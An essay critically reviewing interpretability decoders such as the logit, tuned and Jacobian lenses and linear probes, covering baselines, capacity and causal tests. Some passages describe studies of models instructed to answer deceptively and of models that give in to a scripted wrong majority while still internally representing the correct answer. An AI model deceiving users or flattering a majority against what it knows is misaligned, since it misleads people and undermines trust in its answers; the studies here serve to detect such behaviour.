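The identity term gives the logit lens, and the other term is the best linear prediction of what the later layers will add. That addition may include both a change of coordinates, which a lens should correct for, and new conclusions, such as adding "Paris" to a state that contains "France". Fitting rewards predicting both equally, and one can't tell them apart by inspecting the matrix. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but this objective also rewards predicting both.

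An affine map can hold many such associations. With GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, it can send each of 768 independent directions to any output, but it can't make one association depend on another feature. If it adds "Paris" whenever a state contains "France", it will do so whether the question is about the capital or the language. Prompts where the usual association gives the wrong answer are therefore a useful test. A lens that returns "Paris" halfway through a question about France's second-largest city may be adding the word rather than reading it from the state.

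### The layer-zero control

A lens applied before the first layer can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. A later layer's score must beat this baseline to be evidence that the layer uses context.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the accuracy of both lenses from the embedding to the end of GPT-2 Small, on 204,800 tokens of WikiText-103. Accuracy here must mean predicting the true next token, since agreement with the model's own output would be 100% after the last layer.

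| State decoded | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| After layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

After one layer, the tuned lens reaches 23% of the model's final accuracy. However, its accuracy has risen only 5.5 points from the embedding, about 15% of the 35.5-point gap between the embedding and the model's final accuracy.

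Even 3.5% is too low a baseline. "The" makes up 4 to 5% of ordinary English text, so a decoder that always returned it would probably have beaten the tuned lens at the embedding. A table of each token's most frequent successor would do even better, because it would also correctly predict cases like "York" after "New". The affine map evidently failed to extract much of the information the current token gives about the next one.

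This makes the jump from 3.5% to 9.0% ambiguous. The first layer's attention brings in earlier tokens, but its feed-forward part transforms the current token without using any context. That transformation may account for some of the gain by making it easier for an affine map to use statistics about which tokens tend to follow the current one. Counting which tokens follow each token in a large corpus would give a baseline that doesn't depend on the lens.

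The gap between the two lenses is also ambiguous. The tuned lens is 6.3 points ahead on average over the first four layers, and Balogh describes it as correcting the logit lens's underestimates. That description is right if the tuned lens's learned map only changes coordinates. If the map also adds statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, learned from the text it was fitted on, the tuned lens overstates what those layers have computed.

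Subtracting the baseline's score can itself mislead, because a later layer may overwrite the current token while adding information from context. The subtraction then penalises the layer for losing something that was available at the start. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the decoder the embedding $h_0$ together with the layer's state:

$$\text{Gain}_\ell=\text{Perf}\big([h_0;\,h_\ell]\big)-\text{Perf}\big([h_0;\,0]\big).$$

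With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The conditional version showed that only the information already available from the embedding faded, while the information from context lasted much deeper into the network. The correction made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

For a tuned lens, this would mean fitting one map to both vectors and another to the embedding alone, then comparing their losses.

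### SimLens as the opposite extreme

SimLens has no fitted weights, so it can't have memorised answers or anything else from a fitting text. But it runs all the model's remaining layers on the start token and the last prompt token, which takes far more computation than applying an affine map. After layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the remaining layers have about 3.2 billion weights, compared with 16.8 million in a tuned lens's matrix. If SimLens returns the right answer, the two tokens' states are enough for the model to reach it. The last token's state may already contain the answer, or it may contain the question and the options in a form that later layers still have to compare.

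Ma and colleagues report that SimLens's accuracy on ARC is 24.3% at layers 0 and 12, and 65.5% at layer 16. SimLens has four more layers to compute with at layer 12 than at layer 16, yet its accuracy at layer 12 is no better than guessing among four options. The improvement must therefore depend on information that reached the last token between layers 12 and 16.

The later layers, which Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task, supply the answer's format. An answer counts as correct only if it ranks above every other token in the vocabulary, so the decoder can be right a quarter of the time at layer 0 only if it returns an option label almost every time.

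The start token carries no information about the question, so removing it shows how much the score depends on the decoder. Without the token, accuracy at SimLens's best layer fell by an average of 10.7 points across six combinations of model and dataset. For Vicuna-7B on healthcare questions, it fell from 51.2% to 13.2%, which is worse than choosing an option at random.

#### The linear probe

Ma and colleagues also trained a linear probe on ARC, and it recovered the answer at a much earlier layer than the logit lens did. At layer 15, the last token's states already formed partly separate clusters for the answer choices.

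A linear probe that predicts the correct label on held-out questions is better evidence than SimLens's accuracy that the answer is already in the intermediate layer. Whether "B" is right depends on how the question relates to the option labelled B, and a linear probe can't make that comparison from separate features. If the probe succeeds, the model has probably made the comparison already. The questions must be held out because, with a few thousand questions and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit almost any labels it was trained on. A control probe trained on shuffled answers would show how much of its accuracy is chance.

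#### Whether the correct option leaks the answer

In another ARC experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the start token and replaced the other state.

| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token of the correct option | 61.4% |
| Token of a wrong option | 48.2% |
| Neutral padding token | 25.9% |
| All zeros | 25.2% |
| Random noise | 24.9% |

The 61.4% may be inflated, because choosing the correct option's token requires the answer key. But if SimLens simply copied the option it received, it would score close to 100% with the correct option and 0% with a wrong one. If it ruled out the wrong option and guessed among the other three, it would score 33%. It scores 48.2% with a wrong option, so the inserted state must contain information about the question. This is possible if the state comes from the option's position in the prompt, where attention has access to the question.

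Someone who picked an option at random instead of using the answer key would score about 51.5%, a quarter of the first figure plus three quarters of the second. Knowing the key therefore adds about 10 points. This leak doesn't affect SimLens's main results, which use the last prompt token and need no key.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the retained token acts as a "semantic anchor". The three scores near 25% only weakly support this. Padding, zeros and noise contain no information about the question, so no decoder could do better than chance with them, whatever role the token normally plays.

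### Plotting score against capacity

Decoding the same states with lenses of several sizes shows more than any single score. If a tiny lens does almost as well as a large one, the information is probably in a simple form. If the score keeps rising with capacity, the information may be in a more complicated form, or the decoder may be computing part of the answer itself.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) shrank the linear shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues by more than 97%. Each small shortcut normalises the state, compresses it to 1% of its width and expands it again, so a GPT2-XL state of 1,600 numbers passes through 16. Seshadri measured how often the decoded top token matched the model's. On GPT2-XL, Phi3-Mini and Llama2-7B, the small shortcuts beat the untransformed states up to at least half the model's depth. The full-sized shortcuts beat the small ones throughout.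 In the last layers, the untransformed states also beat the small shortcuts, which discard most of a state that is already close to its final form.

Seshadri was surprised that such heavy compression could help at all. It is less surprising if early decoders mostly choose among a few common tokens, since 16 numbers are plenty for that. The small shortcuts' scores were also steady across layers, which is expected if much of the score came from the decoder. Comparing these scores with the score of a constant guess would test this explanation.

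On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues varied the rank of their lens's correction. Doubling the rank from 32 to 64 lowered the average KL divergence from the model by 0.096, but doubling it again to 128 lowered it by only 0.026. In the late layers, a low-rank correction did almost as well as a full matrix. At the earliest layer, the gap closed much more slowly as the rank increased, so early readings are the most sensitive to the decoder's capacity.

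Two groups disagree about whether lens maps are intrinsically low-rank. Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, describe them that way, based on models from the OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that cutting a trained full-rank correction down to rank 64 raised the last layer's divergence by 54%, but a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. A good low-rank map can therefore exist even when the full map isn't low-rank, because a map only has to work on the states the model produces.

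*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across its tasks, nonlinear decoders succeeded at earlier layers than either the logit lens or a tuned lens. This was true even though the tuned lens raised accuracy on a geography task at layer 22 of Gemma from 0.260 to 0.698. At those earlier layers, the nonlinear decoder may be doing part of the computation that the model itself completes only in later layers.

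More capacity can also lower a score in practice, because the inequality above applies to the best decoder in each family, and training may not find that decoder. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports one case where a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. This suggests that restricting the probe to linear maps hadn't caused it to miss any information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the curve with a single number, the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A more complicated probe therefore scores better only if its predictions save more bits on the labels than its extra complexity adds.

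Lenses with equal capacity and almost equal scores can give different readings. At rank 384, the correction of Pettyjohn and colleagues has as many weights as a full matrix and nearly the same average divergence from the model (0.539 compared with 0.543). Yet the two lenses return the same top token at only 79.3% of positions, averaged over the layers.

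## Whether the model uses what the decoder reads

A lens can correctly read information that the model's later layers ignore, and no score computed from readings alone can rule this out. *Refit the Probe* gives an example of a state that stores the same yes-or-no fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$. Suppose the later layers use only the first copy and a lens reads only the second. This lens returns the same tokens as one that reads the first copy, so the two lenses have the same perplexity, agreement, accuracy and transfer gap.

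A researcher can tell them apart by changing only the second copy and letting the computation continue. The lens's reading changes, but the model's output doesn't. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore treats logit-lens readings as evidence of what a state represents and separately tests whether the model uses that information by intervening on the states.

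Belrose and colleagues set two requirements for a lens. Directions in the hidden state that influence the lens's output should also influence the model's output, and changing them should shift both outputs towards the same tokens.

### Causal basis extraction

To test the first requirement, Belrose and colleagues needed a way to delete a direction and measure the effect. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they replace the state's component along $v$ with its average over a dataset. With $\bar h$ for the average state, the altered state is

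$$r(h,v)=h+\langle \bar h-h,\,v\rangle\,v.$$

The influence of $v$ on a decoder $f$ is the expected KL divergence between the decoder's output before and after the deletion:

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb E_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

They replace the component with its average because setting it to zero can do unrelated damage. Suppose the component is 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. Replacing it with 11 moves each state by 1 and removes the difference between the two kinds of input. Replacing it with 0 moves each state by 10 or 12, which also removes a constant that later layers may rely on.

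Causal basis extraction then has three steps:

1. Find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to the first, then the most influential one at right angles to both, and so on.
3. Delete each direction from the model's own states, run the remaining layers, and compare the effect on the model's output with the effect on the lens.

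Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens from the Pile. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but only a small one on the model.

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a lens may rely on features that merely predict what attention will later bring in from other tokens. Changing those features would change the lens's reading but not the model's output. Directions with this effect are absent at layer 18, which is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't depend heavily on such features there.

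The correlation is harder to interpret without a baseline. States vary much more along some directions than others. Deleting a high-variance direction changes the state more, so it will tend to affect both the lens and the model more, even if they use the direction differently. Ranking the directions by variance alone would show how much of the 0.89 correlation variance explains.

The model was also more sensitive than the lens. Deleting even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that the researchers deleted each direction at every token position, so later positions also received altered information through attention, while the lens decodes each position separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that the logit lens can't measure effects that pass through later layers.

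The procedure is better at checking what the lens uses than at finding what it misses. Once the search has found every direction that affects the lens, nothing determines how it divides the remaining space. A feature in that space that matters only to the model could therefore be spread across hundreds of directions, each with a small effect. A more direct test for missing features would be to run the search on the model first, then delete the resulting directions from the lens's input.

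### Stimulus-response alignment

Influence measures the size of a change but not its direction. A deletion could make "dog" more likely under the lens and less likely under the model, and both influences would still be large. To test the second requirement, Belrose and colleagues compared the change an intervention causes in the lens's output distribution, which they call the stimulus, with the change it causes in the model's, which they call the response.

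Let $s_v$ be the change in the lens's log-probability for token $v$, and $r_v$ the change in the model's. Let $w_v$ be the model's probability for $v$ before the intervention, which keeps rare tokens from dominating. Subtracting the weighted averages gives $\hat s_v=s_v-\sum_u w_u s_u$ and likewise $\hat r_v$. The alignment is then a cosine:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_v w_v\,\hat s_v\,\hat r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v\,\hat s_v^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_v w_v\,\hat r_v^2}}.$$

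The alignment is 1 if the lens and the model shift towards the same tokens in the same proportions, and −1 if they shift in opposite directions. Suppose the model's original probabilities are 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "fish". An intervention raises the score of "dog" by 1 in both the lens and the model, but lowers "cat" by 1 in the lens and "fish" by 1 in the model. The alignment is 0.65 because the same token gains in both, but different tokens lose.

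For the intervention, Belrose and colleagues took the ten directions that most influence the lens. At one token position at a time, they replaced the state's components along these directions with those from a different, randomly chosen input. On Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers for both lenses. This rise is expected because fewer layers remain between the state and the output, and after the last layer the logit lens is identical to the model.

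The tuned lens had higher alignment than the logit lens at every layer, but only "somewhat higher" despite its much lower perplexity. One reason may be that the tuned lens adds the same constant vector before and after the intervention. This vector accounts for much of the lens's perplexity advantage in early layers, but it cancels out of the stimulus except for its effect on normalisation, so the alignment score mostly tests the fitted matrix.

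Each lens was also tested on its own ten directions, so the comparison changes both the lens and the directions. The tuned lens could have scored higher because it responds more like the model, or because any lens would do well on its directions. Applying the same interventions to both lenses would separate these explanations.

Li and Janson developed a lens that did better on versions of both tests. It keeps the model's later feed-forward layers but replaces the output of each later attention layer with a fitted constant, so no further information can arrive from other tokens. On GPT-2 XL, it had significantly better causal scores than the tuned lens at every layer.

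Part of that advantage follows from the design, since a lens that contains more of the model tends to respond to changes as the model does. A lens made of all the remaining layers would score perfectly, even if those layers were still computing the answer, as they may be in SimLens. Causal tests can therefore show that a lens depends on the same features as the model, but not that the model has already computed the decoded answer at that layer.

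### Readable information that has little effect

More recent causal tests mostly examine linear probes, not lenses. They show that a decoder can be accurate even when much of what it relies on has little effect on the model's output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. They had instructed the model to answer deceptively. They split the states at layer 20 into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

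Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading almost five times as much as deleting the shared features did.

The gap between shared features (12.2%) and probe-only features (8.5%) was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to rank the features. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their effect on the output. The more useful finding is that strong alignment with an accurate probe was a poor guide to what the model used.

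*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B. For all four concepts tested, deleting features that contributed only to a probe never changed the model's top token, while deleting features that contributed only to the output always did. The study defined these groups by tracing what contributes to the output, so the result mainly confirms that the tracing worked.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared a probe with a lens in Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model. When prompts had led the model to repeat a falsehood, deleting the false word's lens direction restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. Deleting the direction of a probe that was 77% accurate restored it in none. The comparison is biased towards the lens, because deleting a word's lens direction across layers 19 to 29 of 32 directly lowers that word's score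 near the output. The 11 correct answers are still informative, since suppressing one wrong word doesn't by itself supply the right one.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested whether the information a language model represents most faithfully is also the information it uses most. The test covered six kinds of demographic identity and intervened at every layer. The type with the clearest causal effect was the one the model represented least faithfully, and the correlation between fidelity and causal strength was never significantly positive. With only six types, however, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

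### Steering towards answers that a lens cannot read

Failing to decode information from a layer is weak evidence that the information is absent, just as decoding it is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* looks for cases where an intervention makes a model give an answer that a lens doesn't decode. It uses twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, each with eight prompt wordings. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

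For each task and wording, the study computes a function vector, which is the model's average state at the end of 15 prompts with worked examples minus its average state on the same 15 questions without examples. Adding a multiple of this vector to the state on a question without examples often makes the model perform the task. The study counts a task as steerable if this produces correct answers more than 10% of the time, and as decodable if, at the best layer, the logit lens ranks the answer's first token in its top ten on more than 10% of questions without examples.

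Of the 72 pairings of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, ten were only steerable, three were only decodable, and one was neither. Some gaps between steering and decoding were very large. On Llama's base model, steering with the best wording produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens decoded it on only 5.6% of questions.

However, the lens was applied to states without the added vector, and the model rarely gives the answer from these. Llama's base model named the capital on only 8% of bare questions, compared with 84% when the prompt included five examples. The 5.6% also comes from the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output, so the low score accurately reflects what the model was about to produce.

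Reading the states after adding the vector is a fairer test, and the results differed between models. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens's score for object colours rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. On Llama's base model, its score for capitals never exceeded 7.8%. But steering counts as successful if the capital appears anywhere in the first five tokens the model generates, whereas the lens is scored only on the next token. If the model writes "the city of Paris", steering succeeds, but a lens that correctly reads the next token as "the" is marked wrong.

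The study also decoded the function vectors and got fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense because the same vector serves every question in a task, so one that works for both France and Japan can't specify either capital. It more likely acts as an instruction that later layers combine with the country in the prompt.

Thirteen of 14 gaps remained when the study used a tuned lens. There were 14 gaps here instead of ten, apparently because this check scored the sentiment task differently. But this was the restricted tuned lens described earlier, and the study trained it to match final states by squared error, not to match the model's output distribution. It found the answer slightly less often than the logit lens on five of the six models, averaged over tasks, wordings and layers.

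| Model | Logit lens, answer in top ten | Restricted tuned lens, answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1 instruct | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral base | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral instruct | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-2 base | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 instruct | 3.9% | 3.8% |

A fitted lens that does worse than an unfitted one is a poor test of what fitting could reveal. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases. Three of the other five involve object colours, and the task has only about eight colours. A decoder can put all of them in its top ten without using the state, so this test can't show whether the state contains the right colour.

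The study is therefore good evidence that a vector can steer a model without resembling any answer, but weaker evidence that the models held answers no lens could read. Steering also shows only that later layers respond to an added vector, not that the model normally uses that direction. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an intervention changed the output through a usually dormant pathway.

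### What deleting a direction can miss

Deletion has a weakness too, because the information may survive elsewhere in the state. *Refit the Probe* tested this on small models trained to track a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even. It deleted the direction that a probe had found, then fitted a new probe to the altered states. In every case checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the original.

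The study then kept deleting directions until new probes did much worse, often no better than chance. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set removed between 78 and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The single deletions had therefore greatly understated how much the models used the information.

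The opposite error also occurred, on a task of tracking how deeply brackets were nested. Deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, so the model depended on that direction. But the deletion had not removed the information about depth, because a new probe could still read it perfectly.

Causal basis extraction deletes one direction at a time, so it measures how sensitive the model is to each direction, but not whether the model could do without the information. A direction may have little influence because the model doesn't use it, or because another direction carries the same fact. Deleting a set of directions together helps, but large sets should be compared with random sets of the same size. In the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from 128-dimensional states reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 31 to 64%.

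A decoder can work best at one layer while the model is most sensitive at another. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

#### States the model never produces

An altered state may also be one the model would never produce by itself. Li and Janson point out that replacing part of a model's computation removes information but can also insert false information that conflicts with the rest of the state. For example, if the part of a state that identifies the topic as cooking is replaced with one that identifies it as football, while the rest still concerns cooking, later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about either topic.

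Li and Janson reduce this second effect by replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They tested this on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model must choose the right name. For the median component, the damage was 33% of that from using the average and 18% of that from using a value from another input. Belrose and colleagues used averages for causal basis extraction and values from other inputs for alignment, so their measured effects on the model may be too large. The rank correlation could change if the overestimate varies between directions.

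#### Cost, choice of directions and scale

Causal basis extraction takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate search for each coordinate at each layer. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, so it needs 24,576 searches. A model the size of LLaMA-7B would need 131,072, each in a space with four times as many dimensions. Li and Janson, who call the method "expensive and unstable", replaced the searches with one matrix decomposition per layer. The decomposition finds the directions in which ordinary variation between states most affects the lens's estimate of the final state.

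Both methods produce directions that may not correspond to the model's own features. In causal basis extraction, every direction must be at right angles to the others. If a model represents "dog" and "wolf" by two similar directions and the search finds "dog" first, it can then return only the part of "wolf" that doesn't overlap with "dog", which may not correspond to any concept the model uses.

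Negative results are hard to interpret when the sample is small or the error rate is already zero. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checks its logit-lens readings by deleting directions at four layers and counting how often an answer changes between correct and incorrect, using 60 questions for each 7B model and 20 for each 32B model. If none of 20 answers changed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction had no effect on reasoning errors in a group where the error rate was already 0.0%. That test could have detected an increase in errors but not a decrease.

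The direct causal tests of the tuned lens also used small, old models (Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and the GPT-2 family). Newer models have more layers that can transform or overwrite a state, so a correlation of 0.89 in a 24-layer model may not hold in them.

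## Judging decoders that are not meant to predict the next token

Perplexity and agreement score a reading by how well it matches the next token. The Jacobian lens is meant to show the concepts a model is disposed to put into words, either now or later in the text, so a correct reading can score very badly on both measures. A lens that returned random words would also score badly, so the Jacobian lens still needs to be tested, but against some other source of right answers. The choice of source can determine which lens scores best.

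### A correct reading with a high loss

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", where the next token was "edly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers and ranked "edly" first only in the last few.

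If the lens gives "edly" a probability of 0.0001 at a middle layer, its loss there is 9.2 nats, not far below the 11.5 nats of a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens. Yet "orange" is a good answer, because it names something the instruction asked the model to think about. The target concepts almost never appeared in trials without such an instruction, so the lens wasn't returning fruit by default.

Gurnee and colleagues also made the usual comparison with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it most closely at every depth. The Jacobian lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect". *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to compare how models recognise danger, also warns against treating the lens's distribution as a next-token prediction.

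### Recovering unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues built a more suitable test from six sets of prompts, in which each prompt requires a known intermediate concept. The concept is a single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step facts, word association, prompts in other languages, arithmetic, rhyming verse and typos.

They applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt and counted a concept as recovered at $k$ if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then plotted the share of concepts recovered against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a concept with a best rank of 10 would score 0.5, because it would count as recovered for $k$ from 10 to 100, which is half of the logarithmic axis.

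The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step facts and word association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word association and verse, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

One multi-step prompt shows what Gurnee and colleagues mean by skipping ahead. To answer "red", the model had to identify Mars. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens did include "Mars" at some layers, but the predicted answer pushed it lower in the ranking.

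These prompts disadvantage any lens that predicts the output, which is reasonable given the test's purpose. The scoring rule is more concerning because it counts a hit at any layer, which favours a lens whose readings change with depth. Over 25 layers, a lens with a new top ten at every layer returns 250 different tokens, while one that repeats its list returns only ten. The score also has no control word, so a lens that listed planets whenever a prompt mentioned space would get credit for "Mars".

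Interventions can check a decoder without relying on ranks. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the intermediate concept's direction on the multi-step questions, and the model's output changed about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from either of the other lenses. This partly follows from the definition, because the Jacobian lens's direction for a token is the average gradient of that token's score.

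Swapping one concept for another is more demanding, because a particular new answer has to rank first. On 50 two-step factual questions, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a separate comparison on all three models, these swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

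Replacing "spider" with "ant" could also work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which would be hard to explain if it worked only through the answer.

They also derived concept directions without the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the same concept. A combination of 25 lens directions typically explained only 10 to 15% of the variance of such a direction, but swapping just that part produced the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder produced it on 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses on questions of this type.

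These results don't depend much on how one computes the derivative. Stopping at the second-to-last layer slightly improved recovery, and holding attention patterns fixed could strengthen the causal effects. But a good score would show only which concepts a state contains. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens reveals little about how the model computes them.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

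An independent replication attempt in 2026 compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million). On 60 held-out prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The Jacobian lens had a worse median rank than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two nearly tied at about 220.

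In the small model, the Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. A coding error probably doesn't explain this, because setting the matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the derivatives matched numerical estimates to within one part in a million. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

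The replication's main result agrees with the original paper by Gurnee and colleagues, which also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The replication didn't test whether the lens recovers unspoken intermediate concepts, and models this small may form few of them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2 models, so a correction has less to improve.

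The results on later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to show what a model may output later. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave the tokens at each of the next five positions 8 to 9 nats less log-probability than the logit lens did, which makes their probability lower by a factor of at least 3,000. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the first position to 7.3 at the fifth.

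Even this measure doesn't suit the lens's purpose well. Most later tokens are commas and words such as "the", and log-probability heavily penalises a lens that puts most of its probability on other tokens. A fairer test would check whether the lens ranks content words that appear later in the text above similar words that don't. Until someone runs that test, the result is a reason to doubt the lens on small models, but not strong evidence about large ones.

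#### Winning with nine filler tokens

The replication also tested a reduced lens that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each fitted matrix. This lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it returned only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The entries it kept belonged mainly to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, so the threshold had selected large values rather than meaningful structure. As with Precision@10, a lens could score well by returning common tokens every time.

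The constant in GPT-2's final normalisation adds to this problem because it favours common tokens. On a sample of 300,000 tokens, its contribution to a token's score correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the preference for common tokens can explain the reduced lens's better result but not the ordinary Jacobian lens's worse one.

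Counting the distinct top tokens is a simple way to catch a lens that ignores its input. Another is to score each prompt's reading against the answer to a different prompt, since such a lens will do as well on the mismatched pairs as on the matched ones.

### Subtracting the score of a control entity

A better-designed score gives no credit for words that a lens would return anyway. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used one to study models that give in to a majority. A model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Scripted peers then unanimously give a wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model goes along with them, Ni and Zou check whether its state still contains "Spain", which nobody has mentioned.

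To find out, they decoded the state just before the model's second answer and computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell\in B}\Big(\mathbf 1[\text{rank}_\ell(\text{original})\le 100]-\mathbf 1[\text{rank}_\ell(\text{control})\le 100]\Big).$$

Here, the original entity is "Spain", and the control is an entity that appears nowhere in the conversation, taken from another fact in the same category. If a lens lists countries whenever the topic is geography, both terms rise and the difference stays near zero. Ni and Zou used separate development questions to choose the set of layers $B$ for each model and recorded it before running the test, so neither lens could benefit from layers chosen to fit the test results.

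The table gives the average scores for models that gave in, with three different rank thresholds for the Jacobian lens.

| Model | Jacobian lens, top 10 | Jacobian lens, top 100 | Jacobian lens, top 500 | Logit lens, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

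At the preset threshold of 100, the Jacobian lens found the original entity much more often than the logit lens in three of the four models. But this result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of ten, there would be almost nothing to report outside the smallest Qwen model. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a threshold, the Jacobian lens's advantage disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. The logit lens also ranked the original entity above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

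The choice of layers also favoured the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, because Ni and Zou selected layers where it had already beaten the logit lens on the development questions. For these models, the test could therefore show only that the advantage persisted when the model gave in. Gemma provides cleaner evidence because the rule for choosing its layers did not involve the logit lens.

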